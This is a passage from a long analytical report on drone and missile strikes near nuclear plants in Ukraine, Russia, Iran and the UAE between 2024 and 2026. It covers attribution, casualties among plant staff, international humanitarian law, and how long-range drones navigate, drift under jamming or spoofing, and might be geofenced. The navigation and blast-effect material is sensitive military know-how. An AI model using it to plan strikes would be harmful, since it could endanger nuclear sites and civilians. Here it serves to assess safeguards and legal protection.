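### Why the IAEA names no attacker

Grossi told the United Nations in April 2024 that, to name an attacker, the IAEA would need "indisputable evidence" that the attack or the remains of the weapon came from a certain place. The agency's team at the plant can measure radiation, photograph a hole, recognise drone debris and compare the time of an explosion it hears with the time in the plant's report. To find the launch point, it would need radar tracks, intercepted signals or data from the drone's memory, which the armies hold. The plant's Russian management also controls the team's access, deciding when it has to wait and which parts of the site are too dangerous.

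Grossi cited evidence as the reason for the agency's neutrality, but it has another incentive not to accuse either government. It needs both governments' consent to rotate its staff across the front line and to arrange ceasefires for repairs, and an accusation would put that consent at risk.

Other organisations do assign blame. The campaign group Greenpeace (2026) concluded from a year of satellite images that Russian sabotage and strikes were the sole cause of the damage to the plant's grid connections. Its analysis came out in March 2026, before the strikes on the workshop, laboratory and turbine hall, and covered power lines and switchyards, where repeated images can show damage and troop positions. Such images are much less useful for assigning blame when a small drone makes one hole in a wall.

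Because the agency does not name the attacker, news outlets do so themselves. After a welder died on 29 October, the Russian state broadcaster's website claimed in a headline that the IAEA knew a Ukrainian drone had killed him. EconoTimes' *IAEA Says It Was Told Zaporizhzhia Plant Worker Died in Drone Attack* (2026) records that the agency had not named an attacker or said where the attack took place.

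### Attacks on the people who run the plant

Reports of drone strikes in and around Enerhodar continued through the summer of 2026, including a strike on the town's fire station on 30 June, attacks on 12 July, a strike on a bus stop on 18 August and three incidents on 25 and 26 August. The best-known victim was the plant's chief engineer, whose reported killing on 15 July the IAEA condemned (World Nuclear News, *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP*).

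By late October the management had counted 12 employees killed since April, according to Mamaev's *Гросси призвал немедленно прекратить атаки на сотрудников ЗАЭС* (2026). On 11 November it put the number at 15 and blamed Ukrainian forces for all of them, according to The Straits Times' *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant worker killed in drone strike, Russian management says* (2026). That was the latest count reported by early December. The table lists seven of the deaths. Details of the two in October come from Xinhua's *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant worker killed in Ukrainian drone attack* (2026) and from *Сотрудник Запорожской АЭС погиб при атаке дрона ВСУ* (2026) by RT, a Russian state outlet.

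| Date of death or report, 2026 | Who died | Reported circumstances | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | A driver | At the transport workshop | Plant management |
| 15 July | The chief engineer | Near the plant | Rosatom's head |
| 4 October | A staff member | Driving a vehicle with food supplies | Rosatom's head |
| 29 October | A welder | Riding to work on an electric scooter | Russian media; the IAEA said it had been told of a death |
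| 3 November | A woman employee | In an attack that killed two people | Plant management |
| 9 November | An electrician | Driving to work | Plant management and the IAEA |
| 11 November | An employee | At home after a shift | Plant management |

No outside body has published a matching total. According to *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* (Katola, 2026), the IAEA said that drones had killed the electrician and a worker from the neighbouring thermal power station on 9 November. The IAEA had then recorded three deaths of plant staff since 29 October, one of them alleged only by Russian officials.

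The plant's management said the drone had deliberately targeted the electrician's car. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, accused Ukraine of a "practically permanent manhunt" for plant employees, according to Xinhua's *Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant employee killed in Ukrainian drone attack* (2026). A drone flying to coordinates entered before launch can hit a moving car only by luck, so a pilot probably saw the car and steered at it, or marked it for tracking software. Drones that pick out vehicles on their own exist but are rare. The car was therefore probably the target, but this doesn't show that the pilot knew who was inside, because soldiers in an occupied town may also drive ordinary cars.

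The casualty figures don't settle the question either. Kommersant's *Электрослесарь ЗАЭС погиб от дрона ВСУ* (2026) reports more than 20 Enerhodar residents killed and over 100 wounded since the escalation began. If those figures cover the same months as the management's count, probably more than half of the dead worked at the plant. Pilots may have been looking for plant workers. But workers would also be the easiest people to hit for a pilot attacking any moving vehicle, because they travel to their shifts at fixed hours on a few roads. Ukraine's general denials are about nuclear facilities, so they don't cover attacks on cars in Enerhodar.

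These deaths also endanger the plant, because fewer, more tired staff have to run the diesel generators when the last power line fails. The management said in November that fatigue was growing rapidly. Grossi said staff must be able to work "without undue stress or fear".

### Which law protects whom

Article 56 concerns attacks that may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. Killing an electrician on the way to work releases no radiation, so the article does not cover it. The electrician is still protected as a civilian, and attackers may not target civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Running a power station, even under an occupier's orders, is not direct participation. No military advantage can justify deliberately attacking a protected civilian. Protocol I also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to assume that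 the person is one. A pilot who can't tell who is driving an unmarked car should therefore not attack it.

Prosecutors would find the ordinary rule protecting civilians more useful than Article 56. To prove a grave breach of Article 56, they would have to show that a commander knew the harm would be excessive. They would not have to show this to prove the war crime of deliberately killing a civilian, but they would still have to prove that the pilot knew the driver was a civilian or did not really believe otherwise.

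Article 56 prohibits attacks on the works and on military objectives nearby, and a plant employee is neither. One could argue that killing enough operators would still make the article apply, because a plant that nobody can run may release radiation. The ICRC's legal advisers do count staffing among the facts an attacker must consider before a strike near a plant. But the ordinary rule protecting civilians already forbids the killing, so extending Article 56 to cover it would add very little. Grossi's five principles name staff explicitly, but they are not binding.

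The radiation laboratory and the fire station are civilian objects, so nobody may attack either one unless it is put to military use, whether or not Article 56 covers it. Losing the laboratory could not cause a release of radioactive material, but it could leave emergency teams less able to track one, and Article 56 doesn't address that. The fire station's crew probably have extra protection under the Protocol's rules on civil defence, which list firefighting among the protected tasks.

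Both the ordinary rules and Article 56 can protect buildings on the site itself. A plant that generates no electricity is hard to describe as a military objective, so the ordinary rules prohibit attacking its turbine hall. Weapons stored in the hall could make it a military objective, and Article 56 would then matter because the hall is part of a nuclear power station. It is doubtful that one small warhead there "may cause" a release, since the hall holds no fuel and the reactor has been cold for years. Under the stricter reading that the ICRC's advisers favour, the attacker would need good reason to rule out a release. The 2024 hit on the dome is a stronger case for Article 56, although the charge only scorched the surface.

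The military truck in the April 2024 strike would have been a lawful target anywhere else, but beside a reactor the vicinity clause of Article 56 also has to be considered. A few kilograms of explosive on a truck outside a laboratory would probably not cause a release, but to judge that, the pilot would have to know what pipes and cables ran beside the truck.

### What a geofence would have changed

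A geofence stored in the drones and drawn a few hundred metres outside the plant's perimeter would have covered the reactor dome, the turbine hall and the road between the gates. Whether it would have stopped those strikes depends on who launched the drones and why. Russia says Ukraine hit the turbine hall deliberately. Ukraine says the accusation is a Russian provocation. If Ukraine attacked on purpose, or Russia staged the strike, whoever gave the order could have had the geofence removed first. It would have helped only in a case that neither government describes, such as a Ukrainian pilot disobeying orders and chasing an antenna or a vehicle onto the site.

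Even a drone with a geofence must know where it is. A pilot controlling a drone by cable can navigate from the video, and many small drones carry no satellite receiver. Those that do could be jammed near the plant, where the Ukrainian military says Russia has stationed electronic warfare systems. The drone that hit the road in August 2024 is the most likely to have done so by accident, but if jamming pushed it off course, the same jamming could have disabled any geofence it had.

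None of this would have helped the people in the table. The workshop and the laboratory are about four kilometres from the plant and Enerhodar is about five, so a circle around all of them would need a radius of roughly six kilometres and cover more than 100 square kilometres. It would also shelter every Russian soldier in the town, which Ukraine would be unlikely to accept while Russian troops stayed. The same obstacle defeated the protection zone. A narrower boundary along the road between the town and the plant, active only at shift changes, would require Ukraine to give up much less. Russia would have to keep its military traffic off the road at those hours, and both armies would have to want the electricians to get to work safely.

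## Chernobyl and Kursk: long-range drones, jamming and stray impacts

A pilot probably steered the drone that hit the turbine hall at Zaporizhzhia. The drone that hit the Chernobyl shelter in February 2025 was apparently a long-range one-way attack drone, which follows a route that a planner sets before launch. The drones reported at Russia's Kursk plant and around the South Ukraine plant were probably similar. Most drones of this type have no pilot watching a video feed, so when one hits a nuclear site, the main explanations are that a planner sent it there, it went off course, or air defences shot it down on its way to somewhere else.

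### How a long-range drone finds its way

Russia's Geran-2, a version of the Iranian Shahed-136, cruises at about 180 kilometres an hour with a warhead of 50 kilograms or more. Its autopilot repeatedly checks the drone's calculated position and steers toward the next point on a stored route. That position comes mainly from a satellite navigation receiver, which times radio signals from several satellites to work out its location to within a few metres.

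When a drone loses its satellite signal, it can navigate by inertial sensors. They measure every change in speed and direction, and the computer adds these up to estimate how far the drone has moved from its last known position. They need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them, but small errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration shifts the calculated position by about ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, the drone is 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes. Better sensors drift less, and a drone that also measures its airspeed can limit the error as long as the wind stays steady.

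Jamming drowns out satellite signals, which are very weak at ground level. A drone crossing a jammed area 30 kilometres wide may spend ten minutes relying on its inertial sensors, and it can drift off course in that time. Spoofing feeds the receiver false signals, so the autopilot steers by a wrong position. If the false position is five kilometres east of the true one, the drone ends up five kilometres west of its target.

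| Means of navigation | Effect of jamming | Effect of spoofing | Other sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | No position, or gaps in it | A false position that the autopilot steers by | Wrong coordinates entered before launch |
| Inertial sensors | None | None directly, but a false satellite position can corrupt their starting point | Drift that grows with time |
| Camera that matches the ground with stored images | None | None | Cloud, darkness, snow, old images |
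| Data link to an operator | Cuts off video and commands | A false position on the operator's map, but a true picture | Distance and terrain |

Some newer Russian long-range drones have a camera and a data link, and many have antennas that can partly block out a jammer's signal. These drones are less likely to stray, so a hit by one is more likely to be deliberate.

A drone shot down by air defences can also hit something nobody aimed at. If it loses its engine and lift at 2,000 metres, it takes about 20 seconds to fall and can travel up to a kilometre in that time. With its wings intact, it can glide much further. The warhead often explodes on impact.

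The best evidence of the intended target would be the route stored in the drone's memory, if the memory survived the explosion. Radar tracks and any bullet or fragment holes in the wreckage would also help. The armies hold nearly all of this evidence and publish little of it.

### The hole in the Chernobyl shelter

The New Safe Confinement at Chernobyl is a steel arch 110 metres high, 257 metres wide and 162 metres long. It covers the reactor that exploded in 1986 and the concrete sarcophagus that Soviet crews hastily built over it. The arch keeps radioactive material in and lets workers dismantle the ruins inside with remotely operated cranes.

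At 01:50 on 14 February 2025, IAEA staff in their dormitory at the Chernobyl site heard an explosion and then saw smoke and fire. When they inspected the arch the next day, they found a hole about six metres across through both the outer and inner cladding, according to the IAEA's *Update 276* (2025). The main beams did not seem badly damaged. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which manages the international funds for Chernobyl, puts the hole at 15 square metres, about half the area of a circle six metres across. According to its *Making Chornobyl safe*, the strike also damaged around 200 square metres of panels, the main crane and the ventilation.

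The fire caused much of the damage. It spread through the insulation between the two layers of cladding, where firefighters struggled to reach it, and was still smouldering two weeks later. According to the IAEA's *Update 278*, more than 400 people worked in shifts on the response, and air raid alarms sometimes forced them to stop. Radiation levels stayed normal throughout.

In December 2025, after a full safety assessment, the IAEA's *Update 331* reported that the arch had lost its primary safety functions, including confinement, but that its load-bearing structure had no permanent damage. The arch is no longer airtight, so damp air can now corrode its steel, which was designed to last 100 years in a controlled climate. The reactor's remains are no more dangerous than before, but if the old sarcophagus collapsed, the arch would be less able to contain the dust.

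The EBRD estimates that repairs will cost at least €500 million and says that the arch must be fully working again by 2030 to prevent irreversible corrosion. The main work must therefore start in 2028, and the bank needs firm commitments for it by the end of 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EBRD aims to raise EUR 500 mln by end-2027* (2026). The EBRD (2026) reports that 14 countries and organisations pledged €303 million at a conference in Paris on 9 November 2026. This is about €200 million short of the minimum, not counting some €70 million already in the fund.

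Donors have also approved €30 million for surveys, engineering designs and procurement plans. Chornobyl NPP, the company that runs the site, stresses that this work is not the repair itself. It has signed a separate contract for temporary repairs, according to *ЧАЭС начинает ремонтировать арку над четвертым энергоблоком, поврежденную «Шахедом» в 2025 году*, on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс. The IAEA expected full restoration only after the war. If the war continues into 2028, the donors will have to choose between sending crews to work on the roof during air raids and letting the steel corrode.

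Ukraine's security service identified the drone as a Geran-2 and published photographs of fragments. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that Russia was responsible and said Ukrainian officials had made the claim to disrupt peace talks. IAEA inspectors saw parts of the wings at the site on 15 February, after Ukrainian specialists had taken the rest away. An IAEA team in Kyiv later judged the parts it was shown to be consistent with a Shahed-type drone, but did not assess where the drone came from. Russia launches drones of this type at Ukraine in very large numbers, and to fake the attack Ukraine would have had to fly a captured or copied drone into its own shelter, so a Russian launch is by far the most likely explanation.

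It is harder to tell whether anyone aimed at the arch. The British consultancy McKenzie Intelligence Services called the targeting almost certainly deliberate, because such drones fly to preset coordinates. But a drone with preset coordinates can still drift or follow a false signal. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a retired British colonel, saw no military target near the reactor but thought it impossible to be sure because Russia had launched so many drones. The Ukrainian air force counted 133 that night and said it had shot down 73.

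The size of the arch gives a rough idea of how likely an accident was. The arch covers about 0.04 square kilometres, so a drone that came down at random within ten kilometres of it would hit it about one time in 7,500. A falling wreck or a drone that had run out of fuel is therefore an unlikely explanation. But a drone flying level at less than 110 metres, as these drones often do to avoid radar, could run into the arch. If it crossed a strip 20 kilometres wide at a random point, it would hit the arch about one time in 80. Many drones cross this area on their way south, so such a collision is quite possible over the course of the war.

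The strike came hours before the Munich Security Conference opened. Russia sends drones at Ukraine almost every night, so the timing is only weak evidence of intent, although some commentators cited it. A deliberate strike still seems the most likely explanation, because the drone hit the most prominent structure in a largely empty region. The drone may instead have hit it by accident, because it was off course or its route was carelessly planned. Ukrainian gunfire is the least likely of the three explanations.

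Article 56 probably does not cover the arch, because the plant has closed. If the strike was deliberate, it was still an unlawful attack on a civilian object.

### The spent-fuel store

On 7 June 2026 a drone hit Ukraine's central spent-fuel store, about 15 kilometres from the Chernobyl plant, according to China Daily (2026). The store keeps fuel from Ukraine's working reactors in dry casks. Grossi told the IAEA's board that the explosion had caused significant structural damage to part of the building where fuel arrives, including the office of the IAEA's safeguards inspectors. World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026) reports that the casks stood a few hundred metres away and that radiation stayed normal. Article 56 does not protect separate fuel stores like this one.

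The strike's main effect on safety may be at other plants. Grossi said it was unclear when the store could accept fuel again. Until it does, the reactors that send their fuel there have to keep it on site, mostly in pools that depend on electric pumps.

Ukraine's security service, the SSU, said that a Russian Geran-2 had struck at 02:05 and that investigators had found parts of the drone. The SSU is treating the strike as a war crime. Russia had not responded by the following day, according to China Daily. The parts can show which type of drone hit the building, but only the stored route or a flight track could show the intended target.

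The trade news agency NucNet reported damage to the façade, windows and doors, and said the blast wave affected nearby buildings. This is consistent with a warhead exploding against the outside wall or just in front of it. The planner may have targeted that building, or may have targeted the casks and missed by a few hundred metres, which would be a small error for a drone flying on inertial sensors.

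The drone may also have been heading elsewhere. Euromaidan Press reported that IAEA teams had recorded more than 100 drones in the observation zones around Ukrainian nuclear sites in about two weeks, some only two kilometres from a site. So many flights make a stray impact somewhere much more likely. Still, the store is a small group of buildings in a mostly uninhabited forest, and this was the second hit on a nuclear building in the exclusion zone in 16 months. Deliberate targeting is therefore more likely, though a deflected drone cannot be ruled out. No public evidence shows that air defences had hit this drone.

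### Kursk

The Kursk plant is in western Russia, about 60 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Both incidents there are known mainly from Russian accounts.

The Kursk plant's management said that air defences shot down a Ukrainian drone nearby on 24 August 2025, and that it exploded as it fell and damaged an auxiliary transformer. The transformer caught fire, and the operators halved Unit 3's output. The IAEA said at the time that it was aware of media reports of the fire but had no independent confirmation.

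If the management's account is right, the third explanation covers the impact, but not necessarily why the drone was flying near the plant. Air defences near a plant may shoot down a drone that is attacking it or one that is passing it on the way to a refinery. An attacker who wanted to stop a reactor might well choose an auxiliary transformer, because it supplies the plant's own equipment. But a falling drone could also hit one by chance, so the hit is no evidence of where the drone was going.

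On 17 September 2026 a drone hit the cooling tower of a running reactor at Kursk. Rosatom blamed Ukraine and said the drone had detonated as it fell on the tower of Unit 1 at Kursk-2, the newer part of the site, according to The Moscow Times' *«Росатом» заявил об ударе беспилотника по Курской АЭС-2* (2026). The reactor stayed at full power. Rosatom reported "minor damage", according to The Straits Times' *Drone hit cooling tower on Thursday at Russian Kursk nuclear plant* (2026). The IAEA's statement, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *IAEA Condemns Drone Strike On Russia’s Kursk Nuclear Plant Cooling Tower* (2026), relays what the agency had been told and does not name an attacker.

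A cooling tower removes waste heat from the turbine side of the plant. Serious damage to it would force the operators to reduce power or shut the reactor down, but the systems that cool the core in an emergency do not depend on it. An attacker trying to cause a release of radioactive material would therefore gain little by hitting the tower, although one trying to cut Russia's electricity supply might gain something. Such towers are often more than 150 metres tall, so a low-flying drone can easily hit one by accident.

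Rosatom's use of the word "fell" is weak evidence that gunners had hit the drone or that it was out of control, because Russian officials often describe drone damage in those terms. Without the drone's type, track or stored route, all three explanations of the tower incident remain possible.

### Twenty-two drones around the South Ukraine plant

In late September 2025, two days after Zaporizhzhia began 30 days on diesel generators, observers counted 22 drones in one night in the monitoring zone around the three-reactor South Ukraine plant. Some came within half a kilometre of the site. IAEA staff heard gunfire and explosions at about one in the morning and later visited the spot where one drone had come down. World Nuclear News' *IAEA issues fresh warning over drones near nuclear plants* reports that the crater covered four square metres at the surface and was about a metre deep. The plant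 was not damaged.

The gunfire makes this incident the strongest evidence that a drone was shot down near a reactor, though it does not show that bullets brought down the drone that left the crater. The IAEA's *Update 278* describes a similar incident at the same plant one morning that February, when drones appeared three kilometres to the east and staff heard anti-aircraft fire, then an explosion some distance away.

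Someone trying to hit the plant with 22 drones would probably have hit something, so most of them were probably heading for other targets. Their route may still have been deliberate, either because gunners may hesitate to fire near a reactor or because drones near a plant can frighten people. The public record contains no evidence of either motive. A drone aimed elsewhere could still have hit the plant that night, because any interception within about a kilometre of the fence might have dropped a live warhead inside.

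### What each explanation means for a safeguard

If a planner chose the site as a target, the safeguard has to work before launch. Planning software that rejected coordinates inside protected sites would stop a strike caused by a typing error or by a junior officer acting without permission, but it would not stop a government that wanted to hit the Chernobyl arch.

The same software could prevent some collisions with the arch or a cooling tower, since both are fixed and their heights are well known. It would only have to reject routes that pass too low and too close to them.

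Checking the coordinates does not protect against a deflected drone, because the planner entered a legitimate target. An onboard geofence would need a buffer wide enough to allow for drift. A drone can find its position independently by matching camera images of the ground with stored ones, at least in clear weather. Developers already have a military reason to fit a camera for this, because it also helps the drone hit its target.

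Another option is to make the warhead safe once the drone has lost its position. A 200-kilogram drone arriving at 50 metres per second has about as much kinetic energy as 60 grams of TNT, a tiny fraction of what its warhead releases. It could still tear cladding, and its fuel could start a fire, which did much of the damage at Chernobyl. The bigger problem is that no attacker would want this feature, because a defender could disarm a whole raid by jamming the satellite signal. Limiting the feature to the area around protected sites would remove most of this problem, but the drone would then need to know roughly where it was.

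Onboard software can do little once a drone has been shot down. The attacker can protect nuclear sites by routing drones several kilometres away from them. The defender can help by intercepting drones earlier and by not using spoofing that pushes them towards a plant. At the South Ukraine plant, a wider route would probably have removed most of the danger while still allowing Russia to reach all its intended targets.

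## Barakah and Bushehr: strikes near reactors in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within three months weapons had landed beside two working nuclear plants on opposite sides of the Gulf. Bushehr, on the Iranian coast, has one Russian-designed reactor in operation and two under construction. Barakah, about 550 kilometres away in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has four South Korean reactors that can supply a quarter of the country's electricity. The strikes around Bushehr came during an air war by two states with large targeting staffs. The UAE blames armed groups in Iraq for the drone that hit Barakah.

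### What landed near Bushehr

On 17 March a strike destroyed a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said it hit near the plant's metrological service, which deals with measuring instruments, "in close proximity to an operating power unit", according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. The IAEA confirmed the damage the next day but described the weapon only as a "projectile". UN News dates the strike to 18 March, the day of the IAEA's announcement.

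Another strike on 4 April killed one of the plant's guards, and blast and shrapnel damaged an auxiliary building, according to Iran's semi-official Fars agency, quoted in Daily Sabah's *US, Israel strike Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant, killing 1* (2026). Two days later the IAEA published its analysis of new satellite images, which found that one strike had hit 75 metres from the site perimeter and that the plant itself was undamaged (Tanna, 2026, *IAEA confirms impact of recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant*). Fars and the IAEA may both be right, because shrapnel marks can be too small to see from orbit.

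The IAEA measured the 75 metres from the edge of the site, not from the reactor. That impact may well have been further from the reactor than the one in March, reported at 350 metres, which by Rosatom's account fell among the plant's own buildings. AFP's *IAEA says strikes near Iran nuclear power plant 'must stop'* (2026) reports four attacks on or near the plant up to 6 April.

IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia can often walk to a crater, but they could not do so at Bushehr because the IAEA had stopped all its field inspections in Iran in February. It resumed them only around the start of June, with a routine visit to the plant. Journalists also had less evidence, because Planet Labs, an American satellite company whose pictures many newsrooms use, was holding its images back for two weeks, according to Associated Press' *Satellite images emerge of damage wrought by Iran war* (2026). Satellite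 images can show where a weapon fell and roughly when, but rarely who fired it or what they were aiming at.

Iranian media blamed the United States and Israel, whose aircraft were attacking military sites in the region. According to an analysis in Iran Daily, neither country has said it targeted the plant, and fragments from attacks on nearby military targets may have caused the impacts. Fragments would explain the blast and shrapnel of 4 April better than the destroyed structure of 17 March. A bomb that missed its target, or an Iranian air defence missile that fell back to the ground, could also have destroyed the structure. An American or Israeli weapon is the most likely cause, but no public evidence shows which country fired it or what the target was.

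Fighting flared up again in July, and on the 9th a deputy governor of Bushehr province said that the United States had struck the plant's perimeter, a fishing pier and a military base in Choghadak, a little over 20 kilometres away, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran official says US strike targeted perimeter of nuclear plant* (2026). Grossi said the next day that the IAEA had confirmed attacks near the plant but none on the plant itself, as Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026) reports. His statement is true if "the plant" means the reactor and its safety systems, but it is harder to reconcile with the destruction of a building 350 metres from the core.

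The strikes also led Rosatom to evacuate staff. It had flown about 250 employees and relatives out of Iran by mid-March and still had about 480 people at the site. After the strike of 4 April, another 198 left and about 100 Russians remained, according to Russian state media cited by AFP. Many of them were building the new units, so the figures don't show how many people were left to run the reactor.

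### A military target beside the fence

The IAEA's statement of 6 April, carried by Ammon News, called for the attacks to stop regardless of their intended targets. But if the target 75 metres from the perimeter was a missile launcher, an army would normally be allowed to attack it. Article 56 does not define "in the vicinity" of a plant, and whether the launcher falls within that phrase should depend on what the attacking weapon can do at that distance.

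A standard 2,000-pound bomb holds about 430 kilograms of explosive. At 75 metres its blast raises the air pressure by roughly a tenth of an atmosphere, enough to shatter windows and damage light roofs but not to harm a reactor containment. Its steel fragments fly for several hundred metres and can puncture and ignite the oil-filled transformers that an operating plant needs. A small glide bomb with about 16 kilograms of explosive produces perhaps a quarter of that pressure and throws far less metal. A strike 75 metres from the fence is therefore certainly "in the vicinity" for the heavy bomb, but for the small one it depends on whether a car park or a switchyard lies inside the fence.

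Article 56 did not bind the attackers, because none of the three main belligerents has joined Additional Protocol I. The difference between Article 56 and the ordinary rule of proportionality matters most when a disaster is unlikely. If planners put the chance that a strike on a missile launcher near a reactor causes a radioactive release at one in a thousand, and expect a release to kill a thousand people, the expected toll is one death. A lawyer applying the ordinary rule could accept that toll to destroy a launcher. Article 56 does not allow this calculation. A commander bound by it could still argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance was too remote to count, but not that destroying the launcher justified the risk.

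Customary law still requires attackers to take care near a reactor. They could use a smaller bomb, wait until the launcher moves away, or choose an approach that sends any overshoot into the sea. The American no-strike list and its hazard checks give planners a way to enforce such steps, but the public record doesn't show whether they did so here.

There are signs that the reactor itself was off limits. According to the Iran Daily analysis, American and Israeli strikes concentrated on facilities such as enrichment and fuel plants, and Israel's earlier attacks at Osiraq in Iraq, al-Kibar in Syria and Arak in Iran all hit reactors that were not operating and held no nuclear material. In July 2026, Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the United States of striking the construction site of the Darkhoveyn nuclear plant, according to Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear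 power plant construction site* (2026). Such an attack would fit this pattern. It would not have met the threshold in Article 56 either, because a plant without fuel has no radiation to release.

Diplomatic Courier's *Fraying norm keeping nuclear reactors off limits* argues that recent wars may be weakening the shared restraint around reactors. The strikes near Bushehr only partly support this. The attackers seem to have spared the reactor while accepting, or failing to prevent, impacts a few hundred metres away. If their planning systems included a buffer around the plant, either it was too narrow, someone overrode it, or a weapon missed.

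### The fire at Barakah

Three drones crossed the UAE's western border on 17 May 2026, during an official ceasefire. Air defences shot down two, according to a defence ministry account in World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern after drone strike close to Barakah nuclear power plant*. The third started a fire in "an electrical generator" outside the Barakah plant's inner perimeter. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal, but Unit 3 had to use its emergency diesel generators. They ran for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). UN Geneva's *UN underscores protection of nuclear sites following drone strike on Emirati plant* reports that off-site power returned the next day.

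The Emirati regulator said that all units were "operating as normal". This need not contradict the IAEA, because a reactor can keep running while diesels power its safety equipment. It is less clear how the fire cut Unit 3 off from grid power. Losing a generator would not normally disconnect a reactor from the grid, so the blast or fire probably damaged equipment that brings grid power to the unit, or forced operators to switch that equipment off. A later Emirati statement refers more loosely to "electrical infrastructure".

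The reactor depended on the part, whatever it was. A reactor of Barakah's type produces about 4,000 megawatts of heat, so by the rule of thumb for decay heat it would still give off about 280 megawatts just after shutdown and 40 megawatts a day later. If the diesels had failed, the crew would have had hours to restore power, whereas the crew at Zaporizhzhia would have weeks. In UN Web TV's *Rafael Mariano Grossi (IAEA) on the situation in the Middle East*, Grossi told the Security Council that a hit on the supply lines could make the cores more likely to melt. In the worst case, he said, authorities might have to evacuate or shelter people up to several hundred kilometres away.

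The United Nations titled its summary of the meeting *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, which overstates the danger. The strike removed one layer of protection from one unit, and the next layer worked. If a unit has two diesels and each fails one time in a hundred when needed, both would fail together once in 10,000 times, or more often if a shared fault such as bad fuel stopped both. Two weeks later Grossi said that "to get to a meltdown would take much, much more". But every attack of this kind exposes the plant again to the risk that its diesels fail.

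Military attacks had cut off-site power to operating commercial reactors before Barakah, although the Arms Control Association calls it the first known case. Shelling and fire cut running reactors at Zaporizhzhia off from the grid in August 2022, and in November that year Russian missile attacks on Ukraine's grid forced operating plants elsewhere in the country onto diesel power.

After visiting Barakah on 2 June, Grossi said that the strike had been "a very carefully targeted operation" and that whoever was behind it "knew exactly what they were doing". Kurdistan24's *UAE Nuclear Plant “Carefully Targeted” in Drone Attack* (2026) reports that he based this on the choice of target, since losing external power could have taken the reactor out of service. His statement is unusually firm for an agency that refuses to name attackers, although it concerns their intent and not their identity. Barakah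 stands on an empty stretch of desert coast, far from other obvious targets, so the attackers almost certainly meant to hit the plant. It is less certain that they meant to hit the generator, because only one drone got through and it could have been aimed at a reactor building and missed. Grossi had seen the site, though, and may know more than he has made public.

### The search for an attacker

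The UAE blamed nobody on the day of the attack. World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants* reports that within two days it said the drones had come from Iraqi territory. Psaledakis, reporting for Reuters, writes that the UAE later changed its count to six drones launched from Iraq, a figure that may cover a longer period than the morning of 17 May. Psaledakis adds that Iranian-backed militias in Iraq had claimed attacks on "enemy bases in Iraq and the region" during the war.

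None of the militias claimed this attack, and according to the Arms Control Association nobody has independently verified who was responsible. The drones' arrival over the Saudi border is consistent with a launch from Iraq, but a drone that follows a stored route can approach from any side. Southern Iraq is about 850 kilometres from Barakah, nearly five hours' flight for a Shahed, and radar tracks from Saudi Arabia or the Gulf could show most of that route. *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* (Gambrell and Magdy, 2026) reports that Yemen's Houthi movement claimed in 2017 to have targeted the plant while it was under construction, and that Abu Dhabi denied the claim.

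At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 19 May, the American representative accused Iran of sending drones "either directly or indirectly through proxies". The opening of the UN summary describes the drones as Iranian, but Grossi did not name an attacker in his briefing. Russia also condemned attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, then listed the Iranian sites that the United States and Israel had struck in June 2025. China said that illegal American and Israeli attacks had started the war.

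The UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Attack at Barakah Nuclear Plant*, issued on 26 May, condemned the attack "in the strongest terms" and called it a flagrant violation of international law, but did not say who was responsible. A press statement needs the agreement of all 15 members and creates no obligations. Five days later, 79 states and the European Union blamed "armed factions in Iraq" in the *Joint statement The attack on the Barakah Nuclear Plant* (2026), published by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The group included the United States, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Iraq, Russia, China or Israel. The joint statement also reminds states of their duty to ensure that armed groups do not attack other countries from their territory, which puts pressure on the Iraqi government without accusing it of the strike.

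At a special meeting of the IAEA's board on 5 June, Iran answered that the United States and Israel had carried out "17 waves of attacks" on its own safeguarded nuclear sites, including near Bushehr, according to AFP's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"* (2026).

The Council did not say which rule the attackers had broken, and the answer depends on who they were. If the militia acted under Iran's control, Article 56 does not apply, because the attack belongs to a conflict with a state that has not joined Protocol I. If it acted alone, the treaty's rules for wars between states don't fit. Nor do the rules for civil wars, which concern rebels fighting the government of the country where the war takes place. Many Iraqi militias belong to the Popular Mobilisation Forces, which are formally part of Iraq's armed forces. If this one does, Article 56 might apply, because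 a state can be responsible for its forces even when they disobey orders, and Iraq and the UAE have both joined the Protocol.

If Barakah was a civilian object, the strike was unlawful whether or not Article 56 applies, because customary law forbids anyone to attack civilian objects. An attacker could dispute Barakah's civilian status with an argument that American lawyers use. *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful* (2026), an essay on a Duke University site, contends that power stations can be military objectives because modern armed forces depend on the civilian grid, and cites a RAND analysis of how much the American military does. A militia's lawyer could apply this reasoning to Barakah because the UAE has hosted Israeli air defences and personnel, and American forces use its bases. The lawyer would still need evidence about this particular plant and would have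 to take into account the risk of a radioactive release.

### Attackers with a chain of command and attackers without one

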